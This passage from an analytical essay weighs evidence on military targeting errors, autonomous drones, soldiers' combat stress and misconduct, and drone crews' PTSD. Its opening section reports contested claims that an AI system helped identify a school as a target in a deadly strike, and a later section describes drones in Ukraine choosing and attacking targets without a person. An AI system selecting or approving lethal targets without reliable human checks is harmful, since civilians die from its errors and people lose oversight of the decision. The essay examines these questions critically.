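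President Trump suggested that Iran could be to blame. Within two weeks, a preliminary US military investigation had found the United States responsible, according to The New York Times (2026). The building had once belonged to an Iranian base next door, which US forces were attacking. Officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

In 2019 an analyst recorded that the site looked different, but the note was in a tool with no link to the official target database, The Decoder reports. The database listed the school as a military facility, so reviewing its entry for 30 minutes would have been hardly better than reviewing it for 20 seconds, unless the reviewer also looked for newer information elsewhere.

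Alerts about old intelligence in the Pentagon's target-development platform gave reviewers a reason to check. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to verify the intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency". The sources believed that this had contributed directly to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If the account is true, reviewers could also have saved time by concentrating on the targets with alerts. If, for example, 100 of the 1,000 targets had alerts, spending half an hour on each of those would have taken 50 hours, a tenth of the time needed to review every target equally.

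AI's contribution is less clear. Küsters and Conradie consider it "increasingly certain" that Claude identified the school as a target. The reporting on the investigation doesn't confirm this, and one of the two articles they cite has a headline beginning "AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing". Marijan thinks outdated intelligence was the more likely cause. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, writes that Bloomberg later reported, citing officials involved in the inquiry, that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with old satellite images, flawed intelligence and staff cuts. These accounts are compatible if people relied on the system for checks it had not done, because the software could then have added to the error without choosing the school.

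The strongest evidence is for a fault in the data. The missing link between the two tools was an ordinary software fault, unrelated to machine learning. If users ignored the alerts, that would be a failure on their part, though much of the blame would belong to command policy if their superiors had put speed first or cut the staff who could have followed up the alerts. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which is a legal duty whether or not AI was involved.

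More automation might have prevented this attack. A program that compared the 2019 note with the target list could have flagged the contradiction, and one that blocked a target's release until somebody had confirmed recent information would have made the alerts harder to ignore. Both would have strengthened the human decision, whereas adding another officer to approve the same database entry would probably have made no difference.

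All of this rests on preliminary findings and unnamed officials. The full report was nearly complete in mid-October, but advisers to the defence secretary had told staff that it would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

### Drones that chose targets in Ukraine

In Gaza and Iran, people approved the targets, though the quality of their approval could vary. In two attacks in Ukraine, drones reportedly chose their targets without a person. The first was by the Ukrainian swarm that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut. The main evidence for what the drones did by themselves is their maker's description, and the maker has an interest in how capable they seem.

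The second was the Russian attack in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, which killed three civilians. The physical evidence is better for this attack. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that forensic analysis found no link between the drone and a human operator, and that the drone steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station.

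Sparrow questions whether this drone was fully autonomous, which depends on what the operators chose. If they picked that particular station and the drone only had to navigate there, the weapon was semi-autonomous by the US definition, even if it had little contact with anyone. If they told it to look for propane tanks and it found these ones itself, it was autonomous. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says the operators selected a category, which suggests the drone was autonomous, but he also refers to the station as their target.

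A navigation error by the software seems to have caused the deaths. A pilot with a working video link might have steered around the building or turned away on seeing people, but a pilot cut off by jamming could have done neither. Commanders decided, as a matter of policy, to send an experimental drone against fuel tanks near civilians, which put those civilians in danger whether or not the drone flew well.

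### The missing comparison of hit rates

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of manual and automated guidance that uses similar drones against similar targets, which would help to show whether removing the pilot makes attacks more accurate. Most of the evidence on software in Ukraine is about recognizing objects. Airwars reports that the basic version of Maven that Ukrainian forces received had mixed results because snow, dense foliage and decoys can confuse it.

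Even a large set of combat records could give a misleading picture of automated guidance. Crews may use it mainly when jamming is heavy, which would make it look worse than it is. They may also use it mainly against vehicles in the open, which would make it look better. A fair test would assign the guidance method at random on missions where either method could work, and count the drones that never arrived.

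A hit rate also measures only whether a drone reached its target. Suppose a force launches 100 drones, ten of them at people or objects it has misidentified. If 30% hit under manual guidance, they strike 27 lawful targets and three wrongful ones. If automation raises the rate to 70%, they strike 63 lawful targets and seven wrongful ones. One in ten hits is still wrongful, and more people die by mistake unless the force launches fewer drones.

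Ukraine may be able to produce better evidence than anyone else. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has reported more than 22,000 robotic missions at the front within three months, according to Küsters and Conradie, and the country already uses battlefield data to train targeting models in Delta, its command system. Researchers could use the same data to measure how often automated guidance hits its intended target, but they would also need to identify who or what each drone struck to determine how often the targets were lawful.

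## Whether combat stress causes misconduct

Data on hits and misses in Ukraine, even if complete, would not test whether machines lower soldiers' stress or whether less stressed soldiers behave better. The second question is easier to answer because armies were studying stressed soldiers long before they had targeting software.

*Combat stress* is the strain that danger, loss, fatigue and killing put on people who fight. Anger after an ambush, fear of another and lack of sleep could each lead a soldier to do a different kind of harm, and a machine that relieved one might not relieve the others.

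### What US troops in Iraq admitted

Between 28 August and 3 October 2006, an Army team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq about their mental health and, for the first time, about their treatment of civilians. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, the figure Arkin cites. According to the Army's summary, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007), soldiers were "nearly twice as likely" to mistreat noncombatants if they had high levels of anger, had seen heavy combat or had screened positive for a mental health problem.

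The survey defined mistreatment as damaging or destroying Iraqi property, or hitting or kicking a noncombatant, when it was not necessary. *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007), a Pentagon account, adds stealing to the definition. Insults didn't count. Shooting at civilians wasn't included either, so the survey provides little evidence about wrongful attacks. A soldier who breaks a family's door in anger might also be quicker to fire at their car, but that is an inference.

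The "nearly twice" figure also obscures how much more strongly anger was linked to misconduct than the other factors were. *Stress on Troops Adds to US Hurdles in Iraq* (Carey, 2007) reports that 7% of troops with high anger scores had hit or kicked a civilian, compared with 1% of those with low scores. Troops with mental health problems were only twice as likely as others to have done so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*.

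All these figures depend on what troops chose to admit. The survey was anonymous, but some may still have feared punishment. The wording "when it was not necessary" also left soldiers to judge their own conduct, and an angry soldier may sincerely believe that a kick was necessary.

### What else could explain the link

Troops who see heavy combat may simply have more opportunities to mistreat people, because they also search houses and stop cars. The Army's next survey, *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (U.S. Army Medical Command, 2008), tested this by adjusting for the hours soldiers spent outside their bases. Among junior male soldiers, 19.1% of those with symptoms of depression, anxiety or acute stress reported needless property damage, compared with 9.9% of those without. Opportunity probably doesn't explain the whole link, although hours are a crude measure of it, since a convoy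 driver and a soldier searching bedrooms can spend the same time outside the base.

Misconduct can also cause distress. Thompson and Jetly (2014), in *Battlefield ethics training*, point out that people may suffer lasting harm, known as moral injury, because they did, saw or failed to prevent something they believe is wrong. They think distress and misconduct probably cause each other. A survey that measures symptoms and behaviour at the same time can't show which came first.

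The two surveys offer a rough test of whether less combat leads to better conduct. Among comparable soldiers, the share who had been ambushed fell from 66.2% in 2006 to 52.2% in 2007, and the share who had experienced a bomb exploding nearby fell from 70.2% to 52.3%. Yet reports of needless property damage rose from 10.9% to 13.6%, and reports of hitting or kicking rose from 5.3% to 6.1%. Both increases could be due to chance, but if combat were the main cause of misconduct, one would expect decreases. The surveys covered different units, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that conduct improves by itself when the fighting eases.

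### Ethics training in one brigade

The general commanding US forces in central Iraq responded to the surveys by ordering ethics training for everyone under his command. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, studied its effects in a brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. Leaders at each level taught those directly below them, down to the smallest units. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, soldiers watched film clips, such as the attack on villagers in *Platoon*, and discussed what they would do and what their leaders expected of them.

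The researchers compared two anonymous surveys of randomly selected soldiers. The first took place three to four months into a 15-month deployment. The training followed in the seventh or eighth month, and the second survey took place three to four months after the training. Each survey covered roughly three months of behaviour.

| What soldiers reported | Before training (397 soldiers) | After training (421 soldiers) |
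|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed at noncombatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Damaged property needlessly | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a noncombatant needlessly | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Saw a unit member mistreat a noncombatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Would report a unit member for mistreatment | 36.0% | 58.9% |

The fall in hitting and kicking could be due to chance, but the other changes are too large for that. The soldiers also showed no sign of being less stressed. In the second survey, 26% had fired at the enemy, up from 19% in the first, and 22% screened positive for depression or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), up from 18%. If the training caused the improvement, it changed how soldiers behaved under stress.

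The main weakness is the lack of an untrained brigade for comparison, so anything else that changed in those months could have contributed to the improvement. The two surveys also covered different soldiers. According to U.S. Army Medical Command, reports of misconduct across Iraq rose until about the ninth month of a deployment and then fell, regardless of how much combat soldiers had seen. The brigade's second survey took place in about the tenth to twelfth month, so some of the improvement might have happened without the training. The usual decline probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because it would have had to push misconduct well below its level in the third or fourth month.

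Soldiers may also have become less willing to admit misconduct after their leaders condemned it. Warner and colleagues think this is unlikely because both surveys were anonymous and the second was done months after the training. Reports of other people's misconduct fell too, which supports their view, since soldiers risk less by reporting what they saw than by admitting what they did. Nobody checked whether the effect lasted beyond those few months.

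### PTSD, anger and exposure to combat

In the second survey, soldiers with PTSD had about four times the odds of having damaged property or hit someone needlessly, but this difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for combat exposure, other symptoms and background. Combat exposure was the strongest predictor. Each extra point on a 45-point scale raised the odds by about 7%, which compounds to roughly double the odds across the 11-point gap between soldiers who often left the base and those who mostly stayed there.

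This is good evidence against the popular idea that traumatized veterans lash out, but it can't rule out a smaller effect of PTSD because only 28 soldiers in the analysis had mistreated anyone. Eight of them had PTSD. Depression was associated with nearly triple the odds of mistreatment even after adjustment, though this result was just short of statistical significance.

The combat scale is also hard to interpret because it counts searches of homes and hostile reactions from civilians as well as ambushes and dead comrades. A high score therefore means both more strain and more contact with people a soldier could mistreat. Only the strain is relevant to the claim that calmer soldiers behave better.

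*Unethical Battlefield Conduct Reported by Soldiers Serving in the Iraq War* (2013) separated aggression from PTSD. The standardized coefficients (larger numbers mean a stronger link with misconduct) were 0.30 for aggression, 0.14 for witnessing atrocities, 0.13 for fighting and only 0.04 for PTSD. Two different analyses therefore show that PTSD matters little once combat is taken into account. The result for aggression is less informative than it looks, because misconduct such as kicking civilians is itself aggressive.

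Automation would affect some of these factors more than others. If machines replaced soldiers in firefights, fewer soldiers would see friends die, which is a plausible source of the anger associated with violence against civilians. Automation would not change a soldier's aggressive temperament. Soldiers who still had to search houses would also remain in contact with civilians, even if drones did most of the shooting.

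### Deciding to shoot when frightened or tired

Experiments are better than surveys at identifying cause and effect, and they can test decisions to shoot. Fear could plausibly make those decisions worse. *Stress-Activity Mapping*, a study of police encounters, explains that high arousal narrows attention, so an officer may fail to notice that someone has dropped a weapon.

The experimental results on fear are mixed. In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* (2024), Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues had 79 US soldiers tell friends from enemies by their camouflage in virtual reality. Every mistake brought an electric shock in one session and only a vibration in the other. The threat of a shock did not clearly change how often the soldiers shot friendly figures. Making the two camouflage patterns more similar raised that rate from about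 12% to 28%.

That experiment was a weak test of fear, however, because the soldiers reported hardly any more anxiety under threat of shock than with the vibration, although their hearts beat faster. Cantelon and colleagues acknowledge that earlier experiments found more shots at friendly figures under threat. Fear can also make a shooter less accurate. In one experiment covered by *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of police studies, shooting accuracy fell from 85% to 80% when someone fired back.

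The evidence on fatigue is more consistent, and it shows more effect on judgement than on aim. In *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance*, Head, Tenan and colleagues (2017) tested 20 infantry soldiers firing live ammunition. Before shooting, the soldiers either watched a documentary about trains or spent 49 minutes pressing a button for every digit on a screen except 3. They then had 0.6 seconds to decide whether to shoot each target, based on the position of a white line on it. Mental fatigue from the button task raised their decision error rate from 32% to 48%, but their shots were just as accurate.

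The soldiers were supposed to shoot four in five targets, so they got used to firing and had to stop themselves for the rest. The researchers think people in such tasks often see the signal to hold fire but can't stop in time. The error rates are a poor guide to real combat, because the task was designed to provoke this mistake. The comparison is still a problem for advocates of automation, because the soldiers were tired by a long, monotonous task at a screen, and supervising a machine can be the same kind of task.

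Lack of sleep seems to have a similar effect. In one experiment covered by the review *The effect of sleep restriction on cognitive performance in elite cognitive performers*, 15 soldiers made more errors telling friend from foe after a night with two hours' sleep, but hit enemy targets as accurately as before. Studies that measure only aim can therefore make tired soldiers look safer than they are. For example, *Effects of 36 hours of sleep deprivation on military-related tasks* found no loss of shooting accuracy. Experience may help soldiers shoot accurately when tired, since *Caffeine improves reaction time, vigilance and logical reasoning* cites studies in which sleep loss impaired the live-fire accuracy of conventional troops but not of special forces.

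*The impact of sleep deprivation on decision making* (2000) concludes that a short period without sleep leaves logical, rule-based work intact but makes people worse at dealing with the unexpected and revising their plans. This fits a Norwegian study of 71 officer cadets, who decided moral dilemmas more "by the book" when short of sleep, according to Sleep Education's *Sleep Deprivation Impairs Troops’ Moral Decision-making Ability* (2010). An exhausted officer might therefore apply the rules of engagement correctly to the situation as first reported, then fail to call off the attack when a child appears. Fatigue may have contributed to Ramos's mistake, although the reports he received were also wrong.

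### Killings that stress doesn't explain

Some of the worst crimes in war are deliberate, unlike the errors in these experiments. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe an official inquiry, led by the judge Paul Brereton, into Australian special forces in Afghanistan. Its 2020 report found credible evidence that 25 personnel were involved in unlawfully killing 39 civilians or prisoners.

Brereton concluded that none of these killings was a doubtful decision made in the heat of battle. He found credible information that some patrol commanders had made junior soldiers shoot a prisoner as their first kill, a practice called "blooding", and that soldiers had planted weapons or radios on bodies to make killings look lawful. Repeated tours may have weakened some soldiers' restraint, but a calmer soldier would still have been ordered to shoot the prisoner, and planting evidence takes planning.

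The British marine Alexander Blackman also knew what he was doing when he shot a badly wounded Taliban prisoner in 2011. He told his teammates that it "doesn't go anywhere" and that he had just broken the Geneva Convention. Anger may have contributed, but fear or confusion about the prisoner's status can't explain the shooting. His first remark suggests he counted on the others to keep quiet.

In the 2006 survey, fewer than half of troops said they would report a team member for unethical behaviour. *Confronting Co-workers*, a study of whether military personnel speak up about misconduct, identifies tradition and hierarchy as risks for bad behaviour. Hierarchy can also lead directly to abuse when commanders order it. In *From Enchantment to Disillusion*, an Israeli veteran recalls chasing farmers with two assault dogs because his commanders said the farmers were spying. He didn't believe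 it but felt he had to obey.

Leaders can restrain soldiers too. Major General Gale Pollock, then the Army's acting surgeon general, said of the 2006 survey that under good leadership people don't act on their bad thoughts. A tenth of the troops surveyed admitted mistreating civilians, so some had acted on such thoughts, but Brereton's findings suggest she was right that leaders matter.

Lower stress would do little about any of this. The recordings Arkin wants robots to make would be more relevant, but an ordinary camera could make them too.

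### How much misconduct lower stress could prevent

In the 2007 survey, about 18% of soldiers had symptoms of depression, anxiety or acute stress. The rate of needless property damage was 19.1% among these soldiers and 9.9% among the rest, or about 11.5% overall. If the symptoms caused the whole difference, curing everyone would lower the overall rate to 9.9%, a reduction of roughly one seventh. In units where 30% had symptoms, as among troops in close combat in 2006, the reduction would be a little over a fifth. Both estimates are probably too high, because some of the symptoms will have followed from the misconduct or shared a cause with it.

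Reducing soldiers' anger could have a much larger effect. About 6% of the soldiers in the 2006 survey had hit or kicked a noncombatant. If all the soldiers surveyed had behaved like those with low anger scores, the figure would have been 1%. But this assumes that anger is the only difference between the two groups, and that every soldier's anger could be lowered to that level. New weapons could not do that while soldiers still had to search homes and run checkpoints, because much of this violence happens during those tasks.

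Fatigue may be easier to reduce. Soldiers in the 2007 survey slept an average of 5.6 hours a day. In 2006, only 5% of soldiers had taken rest leave in Iraq, although the average soldier had been deployed for nine months. Machines that took over night watches could give soldiers more sleep, but so could more soldiers or shorter tours. The experiments suggest that more sleep would prevent some mistaken shots, but they are too small and artificial to show how many.

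In the brigade that Warner and colleagues studied, needless property damage fell by 63% after training. Even if the training caused only half of that fall, it prevented nearly a third of the damage. That is about twice what curing every soldier's symptoms might achieve on the generous assumption above. The training took at most an hour and a half per soldier and required no new weapon.

But the type of training matters a lot. About 80% of the troops in the 2006 survey had already received ethics training, yet about a quarter had faced situations in Iraq where they weren't sure how to respond. In the realistic police exercise described in *A Reasonable Officer*, participants with more training were more likely to shoot a suicidal person who held a knife but threatened only self-harm. The exercise doesn't establish that training caused this, but practice in reacting to weapons could well make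 people quicker to fire.

Thompson and Jetly therefore propose building moral dilemmas into demanding field exercises, so that soldiers practise holding fire while tired and under pressure. This seems sensible, but they report no trial of it. Armies could run one by assigning some units to the new exercises and others to the usual ones, then counting wrongful shots in a later exercise and asking soldiers about their conduct. Neither classes nor exercises are likely to stop a patrol commander who wants prisoners killed. Soldiers have to be willing to report him, and their superiors have to be willing to act on the reports.

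## Whether remote and automated weapons reduce operators' stress

An army might want weapons that reduce the strain of combat on its soldiers even if the soldiers' conduct stayed the same. New weapons can move operators away from danger and can hand some of their tasks to a machine, two changes that people often confuse. A Reaper pilot in Nevada is thousands of miles from the enemy but still flies the aircraft and fires its missiles. A Patriot crew in automatic mode leaves most of the work to a computer but may die if the computer misses an incoming missile. Researchers have mostly studied people like the Reaper pilot, so their results are direct evidence about distance but only indirect evidence about automation.

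### PTSD among drone crews

Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms*, surveyed US Air Force crews who flew armed Predator and Reaper drones from bases in the United States. The 1,084 people who responded, about half of those surveyed, included pilots, sensor operators and intelligence coordinators. They filled in an anonymous checklist of 17 PTSD symptoms, such as disturbing memories of a stressful military experience. Forty-seven (4.3%) reported a pattern of symptoms that met the diagnostic criteria. Chappelle and colleagues contrast this with 10–18% among troops returning from deployment, though some estimates for such troops are as low as 4%.

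A later survey, *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019), covered 715 drone personnel who had witnessed at least one traumatic event in real time. Of this more exposed group, 6.15% met the symptom criteria for PTSD, according to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2019).

Medical records show a much lower rate. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber published a study of Air Force pilots' records in the Armed Forces Health Surveillance Center's *Medical Surveillance Monthly Report* (2013). They compared all 709 drone pilots who served between 2003 and 2011 with 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft, according to Psychiatric News' *Pilots Show Similar Mental Health Outcomes* (2013). Three of the drone pilots and 20 of the others, about 0.4% of each group, had a PTSD diagnosis, according to Wallace and Costello's review of research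 on drone crews, *Eye in the sky* (2017). Overall rates of mental health problems were also statistically equivalent after adjustment.

This result is reassuring about drone pilots, but it is a weak test of whether distance reduces stress. Air Force pilots over Iraq and Afghanistan seldom faced an enemy who could shoot them down, so the two groups differed more in location than in danger. Otto and Webber also left out sensor operators and intelligence coordinators, who watch the same strikes.

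*Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) compared 2,856 operators with about 676,000 other enlisted soldiers, using records from 2012 to 2014. Doctors had diagnosed PTSD in 3.26% of the operators and 6.87% of the others. After adjustment for age, time since deployment and other factors, the operators' risk was still 34% lower. Staying at home can't fully explain the difference, since 58% of the operators had been on a combat deployment. They deploy because the Army's drones fly at shorter range and often support the operators' own units. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the Army may select more resilient people for the job, or that operators may play down symptoms to keep it.

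There is little evidence from outside the United States. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) studied 41 Israeli drone operators and found no sign of clinical PTSD. But only 28 completed the most detailed PTSD questionnaire, and a group of that size would contain no cases about 29% of the time even if the true rate were the 4.3% found in the American survey. Operators with more than three years in the job had twice the average depression score of newer ones, though both averages were in the normal range.

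Gal and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which drone operators had more symptoms of combat stress than soldiers who had fought directly. The much larger set of Army records suggests the opposite, although its comparison group includes many soldiers who never saw combat.

### An 8.2% figure that probably counts something else

*Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review by doctors at Chinese military hospitals, reports that a much higher share of the Army operators, 8.2%, developed PTSD within 24 months. It cites Nelson and colleagues for this figure, but their paper doesn't contain it and reports 3.26%.

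The same number does appear in Wallace and Costello's account of the Air Force pilots, as the share of drone pilots with any recorded mental health outcome, including counselling for problems with a partner or family. The figure for pilots of crewed aircraft was 6%. The most likely explanation is that someone confused the two studies, though the match could be a coincidence.

The error matters because Xue and colleagues argue that PTSD is about as common among drone operators as among some combat troops, or more common. A rate of 8.2% would be close to the 10–18% that the review gives for deployed combat troops, but the correct rate is less than half the rate among other soldiers in the same study.

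### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Participants | Measure | PTSD rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chappelle and colleagues | 1,084 Air Force drone crew | Anonymous symptom checklist | 4.3% |
| *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* | 715 Air Force drone personnel who had witnessed trauma | Symptom criteria | 6.15% |
| Otto and Webber | 709 Air Force drone pilots | Diagnosis in medical records | 0.4% |
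| Nelson and colleagues | 2,856 Army drone operators | Diagnosis in medical records | 3.26% |
| Gal and colleagues | 41 Israeli drone operators | Questionnaires | No clinical cases |

The number of people a checklist identifies as possibly having PTSD depends heavily on the cut-off. Of the 47 people who met the criteria in the 2014 survey, only 17, or 1.6% of all respondents, scored 50 or more, the usual threshold for high risk. An earlier Air Force survey of 670 operators found a rate of 5% using the same threshold. The rate seems to have fallen by about two-thirds, though the two groups may not be comparable because the earlier survey was done in person and had a lower response rate. Between the surveys, the Air Force placed psychologists with security clearances in drone units, which may have helped.

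Clinical interviews are more reliable than checklists for diagnosing PTSD. *Prevalence of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operators*, by Wood, Chappelle and colleagues, used clinical interviews with US Air Force crews and found no current cases of PTSD due to remote warfare, according to Gal and colleagues.

Medical records have the opposite weakness, because they include only people who sought help. Pilots have a strong reason not to seek it, since a diagnosis can ground them. Wallace and Costello cite research in which military personnel were two to four times as likely to report symptoms in an anonymous survey as in a screening that identified them. If diagnoses were underreported to the same degree, the 0.4% in the pilots' records would imply a true rate of roughly 0.8% to 1.7%. The top of that range is close to the survey result with the stricter cut-off, so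 the surveys and the records may conflict less than they seem to.

Xue and colleagues write that strike crews suffer more guilt and burnout than surveillance-only crews, but they again cite Nelson and colleagues, who made no such comparison. An Air Force survey that Wallace and Costello describe found the reverse for burnout, with more exhaustion and cynicism among crews of unarmed surveillance drones than among crews of armed ones. It is plausible that strike crews feel more guilt, but that needs better evidence.

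### Exhaustion from shifts and short staffing

Burnout, a state of exhaustion and cynicism about one's work, is more common than PTSD among drone crews. Chappelle and colleagues cite a survey of 296 Air Force operators in which 14–26% had high levels of exhaustion and 7–17% had high levels of cynicism. In the 2014 survey, about a third of the operators who did not meet the criteria for PTSD had trouble sleeping.

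Crews told Air Force researchers that their main sources of stress were too few staff, extra duties, rotating shifts and long hours. More than 60% of those in the 2014 survey changed shifts every one or two months. Operating from home is also difficult because crew members can be back with their families an hour after a combat mission, without the comradeship that helps protect deployed troops from stress.

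Long hours may also contribute to PTSD. People who worked 51 hours or more a week were 2.4 times as likely to meet the symptom criteria as those who worked less, and those with more than two years in the post were 2.6 times as likely as newer staff. However, when Chappelle and colleagues accounted for age, rank, shift schedule and other factors, both ratios fell below 1.8 and could have been due to chance. The link with long hours is also hard to interpret because people who work longer are more tired and also see more of the war. Full-time operators watch 30 to 50 hours of battlefield surveillance a week.

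An air force could relieve much of this exhaustion with more crews and steadier shifts, without changing its weapons. Moving operators out of danger doesn't reduce it, and may make it worse if commanders assume that crews who sleep at home can work indefinitely.

### Watching people before and after killing them

Drone crews are far from danger but often have a closer view of killing than fast-jet pilots do. They may watch someone for days or weeks before a strike, then stay overhead to count the dead. This experience can cause moral injury even if the operator was never afraid.

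DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025) describes a 2023 review that collected accounts from operators and analysts, who attributed mental health problems to frequently viewing violence, including civilian deaths. Such accounts show that the problem exists but not how common it is. In 2017, Wallace and Costello looked for studies of moral injury in drone crews and found none.

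In the 2019 survey, operators were more likely to have PTSD symptoms if they had witnessed more events in which bystanders died, and if they felt they shared responsibility for a bystander's death. This is consistent with guilt causing the symptoms, but operators who already have symptoms may also blame themselves more. If bystander deaths cause the symptoms, better targeting would protect crews as well as civilians. Advocates of automation usually argue the reverse, that calmer operators target better.

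Xue and colleagues propose a new category, "digital moral trauma". They argue that PTSD in ground troops comes mainly from fear, while drone operators suffer mainly from guilt and often don't qualify for a PTSD diagnosis because nobody threatened them. The distinction between fear and guilt is useful, but they overstate the diagnostic problem. Witnessing a death can be enough for a diagnosis, and the current American diagnostic manual also counts repeated exposure to gruesome details on a screen as part of a job.

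Guilt is probably not the main problem for most distressed operators. In the interviews by Wood and colleagues, the more distressed operators did not consider remote warfare a major cause of their distress. Some may have been unwilling to admit that it was, but their answers fit the surveys in which crews complained mostly about hours and staffing.

### How automation changes the operator's work

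Software can fly the aircraft, search the video or track a vehicle, which leaves the operator with less to do when little is happening. But the operator still has to monitor the software, and attention can lapse during long periods of watching. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved round a dial in regular steps and occasionally made a double step. They missed more of the double steps after the first half-hour. People also tend to find such tasks demanding and stressful, even though they rarely have to act.

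Gal and colleagues cite a study of more than 800 drone operators, which found that having to stay alert to sights and sounds for long periods contributed greatly to fatigue and burnout. They add that tired operators may perform badly, which can make them feel helpless and more stressed. Monotony can also impair decisions to shoot, as it did in the button-pressing experiment with infantry soldiers.

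The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation tends to take over the easy parts of a job and leave people with the emergencies, which they then get less practice at handling. Sudden takeovers are also hard because someone who has been supervising an aircraft may have to work out its height, its course and who is below in the seconds before a decision, while a pilot who has been flying by hand already knows these things. The Patriot crews of 2003 faced a similar problem.

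The effect on stress also depends on what commanders do with the time saved. Suppose software reduces the time a drone needs its pilot's full attention from the whole of each hour to a quarter of it, and the force then gives each pilot four drones. The total work is unchanged. But if the drones need attention at unrelated times, the pilot will have nothing to do for about 19 minutes of the hour and too much to do for about 16, when two or more drones need attention at once. If the pilot had kept one drone, the same software would have made the job easier, though perhaps duller.

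### Crews within the enemy's reach

The American studies mostly describe people the enemy can't reach. In Ukraine, crews who fly short-range attack drones usually work close enough to the front for artillery and other drones to hit them. They may therefore fear for their lives like other soldiers under fire and also see their targets in close-up, as Reaper crews do.

Evidence about Ukrainian troops in general suggests how severe the first of these can be. *Psychological resilience in trench warfare*, a 2025 paper, describes relentless bombardment and constant difficulty telling friends from enemies, and notes that Ukraine mobilized half a million civilians without combat experience early in the war. Xue and colleagues cite a study that found complex PTSD, which adds lasting problems with emotions, self-image and relationships to the usual symptoms, in 21.5% of Ukrainian personnel exposed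 to combat. That is several times the rate of ordinary PTSD that American surveys find in drone crews, but it isn't a rate for Ukrainian drone crews, whose rate may be higher or lower than the infantry's.

Planned American research may do little to answer this question. The final draft of the US defence bill in December 2025 called for a study of PTSD, burnout and moral injury among drone operators and the analysts who work with them. The study would compare them with aircrews who have flown in combat and with people in ground combat roles, which would test the effect of distance better than comparing one group of pilots with another. But Molly Campbell, a drone specialist at the Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that the study was unlikely to cover the short-range fighting seen in Ukraine, because US forces have so little experience of it.

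For these crews, automation might reduce danger as well as work. A pilot who steers a drone all the way to its target has to maintain a radio link, and the enemy may use the signals to find the crew. Drones that wait and strike without a link, like those with Occam's software, could let the crew leave before the attack. If those crews turned out to be less stressed, it would probably be because they were safer. Placing the antenna far from the crew might provide some of the same benefit while a person still decides whether to attack.

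### The claim that autonomy would spare operators trauma

In *Killer Robots; An Apologia* (2016), law professor Simmons argues that autonomous weapons could greatly reduce PTSD among drone pilots. If a machine could do the job as well as a pilot, he reasons, the casualties and damage would be the same, but nobody would have to guide the drone to its victims. He accepts that soldiers who decide to deploy the weapons may still develop PTSD, but expects it to be rarer and milder.

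He offers no measurements to support this claim. He links closeness to trauma by citing research on service members whose risk rose with time in forward areas and with seeing others wounded or killed. Drone pilots already work away from forward areas, so autonomy would have to help with the second risk factor. The studies of drone crews described above don't test the claim directly either, because none compares people who choose targets with people who supervise a machine that chooses them.

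Those studies do give reasons to doubt that the benefit would be large. Pilots are a small part of the workforce. Simmons himself notes that a patrol of three or four drones can need as many as 180 staff. Replacing the pilot would not spare analysts the sight of a strike, because they study the images. Nor would it spare communications staff, who have no part in the decision but "are still watching the same feed", as the anthropologist Georgia Butcher told DefenseScoop.

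Supervising an autonomous weapon could also cause guilt. An operator who had two seconds to stop an attack on a family, and didn't, might feel responsible for years despite having had no real chance to judge. Others might feel that the machine did the killing and be less troubled. Which reaction is more common could greatly affect operators' health and how carefully they supervise.

Elizabeth Kinne and Georgi Stojanov (2016) think operators' distress should not be treated as a reason for more automation. In *Grounding Drones' Ethical Use Reasoning*, they call it "the canary in the coalmine", a warning about the ethics of increasingly automated war. Their argument is persuasive when the distress comes from killing bystanders, because removing the operator would remove the warning without preventing the deaths. It is much less persuasive when operators are exhausted by rotating shifts, because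 that exhaustion is not evidence that a strike was wrong.

An air force could test Simmons's claim by introducing more automated weapons to its units in random order. Researchers could then compare crews who had the new system with crews still waiting for it. They would need to measure sleep, workload and symptoms for several years, since PTSD can appear late. They would also need to count the deaths each person witnessed. If automation halved the distress caused by each strike but tripled the number of strikes, total distress would rise by half.

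Letting weapons attack where nobody is watching would be the surest way to spare operators the sight of killing, but it would make it much harder for a force to learn whom it had killed. Analysts reported possible civilian deaths in Kabul within minutes of the strike because they could see the courtyard. If a force recorded its attacks to identify the dead, someone would still have to watch the recordings.

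## How distance and shared responsibility affect conduct

Reducing operators' distress improves targeting only if calmer operators also take more care. An operator who isn't afraid can keep watching a man with a long object on his shoulder until it is clear that the object is a rake. But an operator may also be calm because the man on the screen hardly seems real, which gives the operator less reason to keep watching. Both operators would report low stress, so researchers can't tell from a symptom survey whether an operator is patient or detached.

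### Numbed killing and the moral buffer

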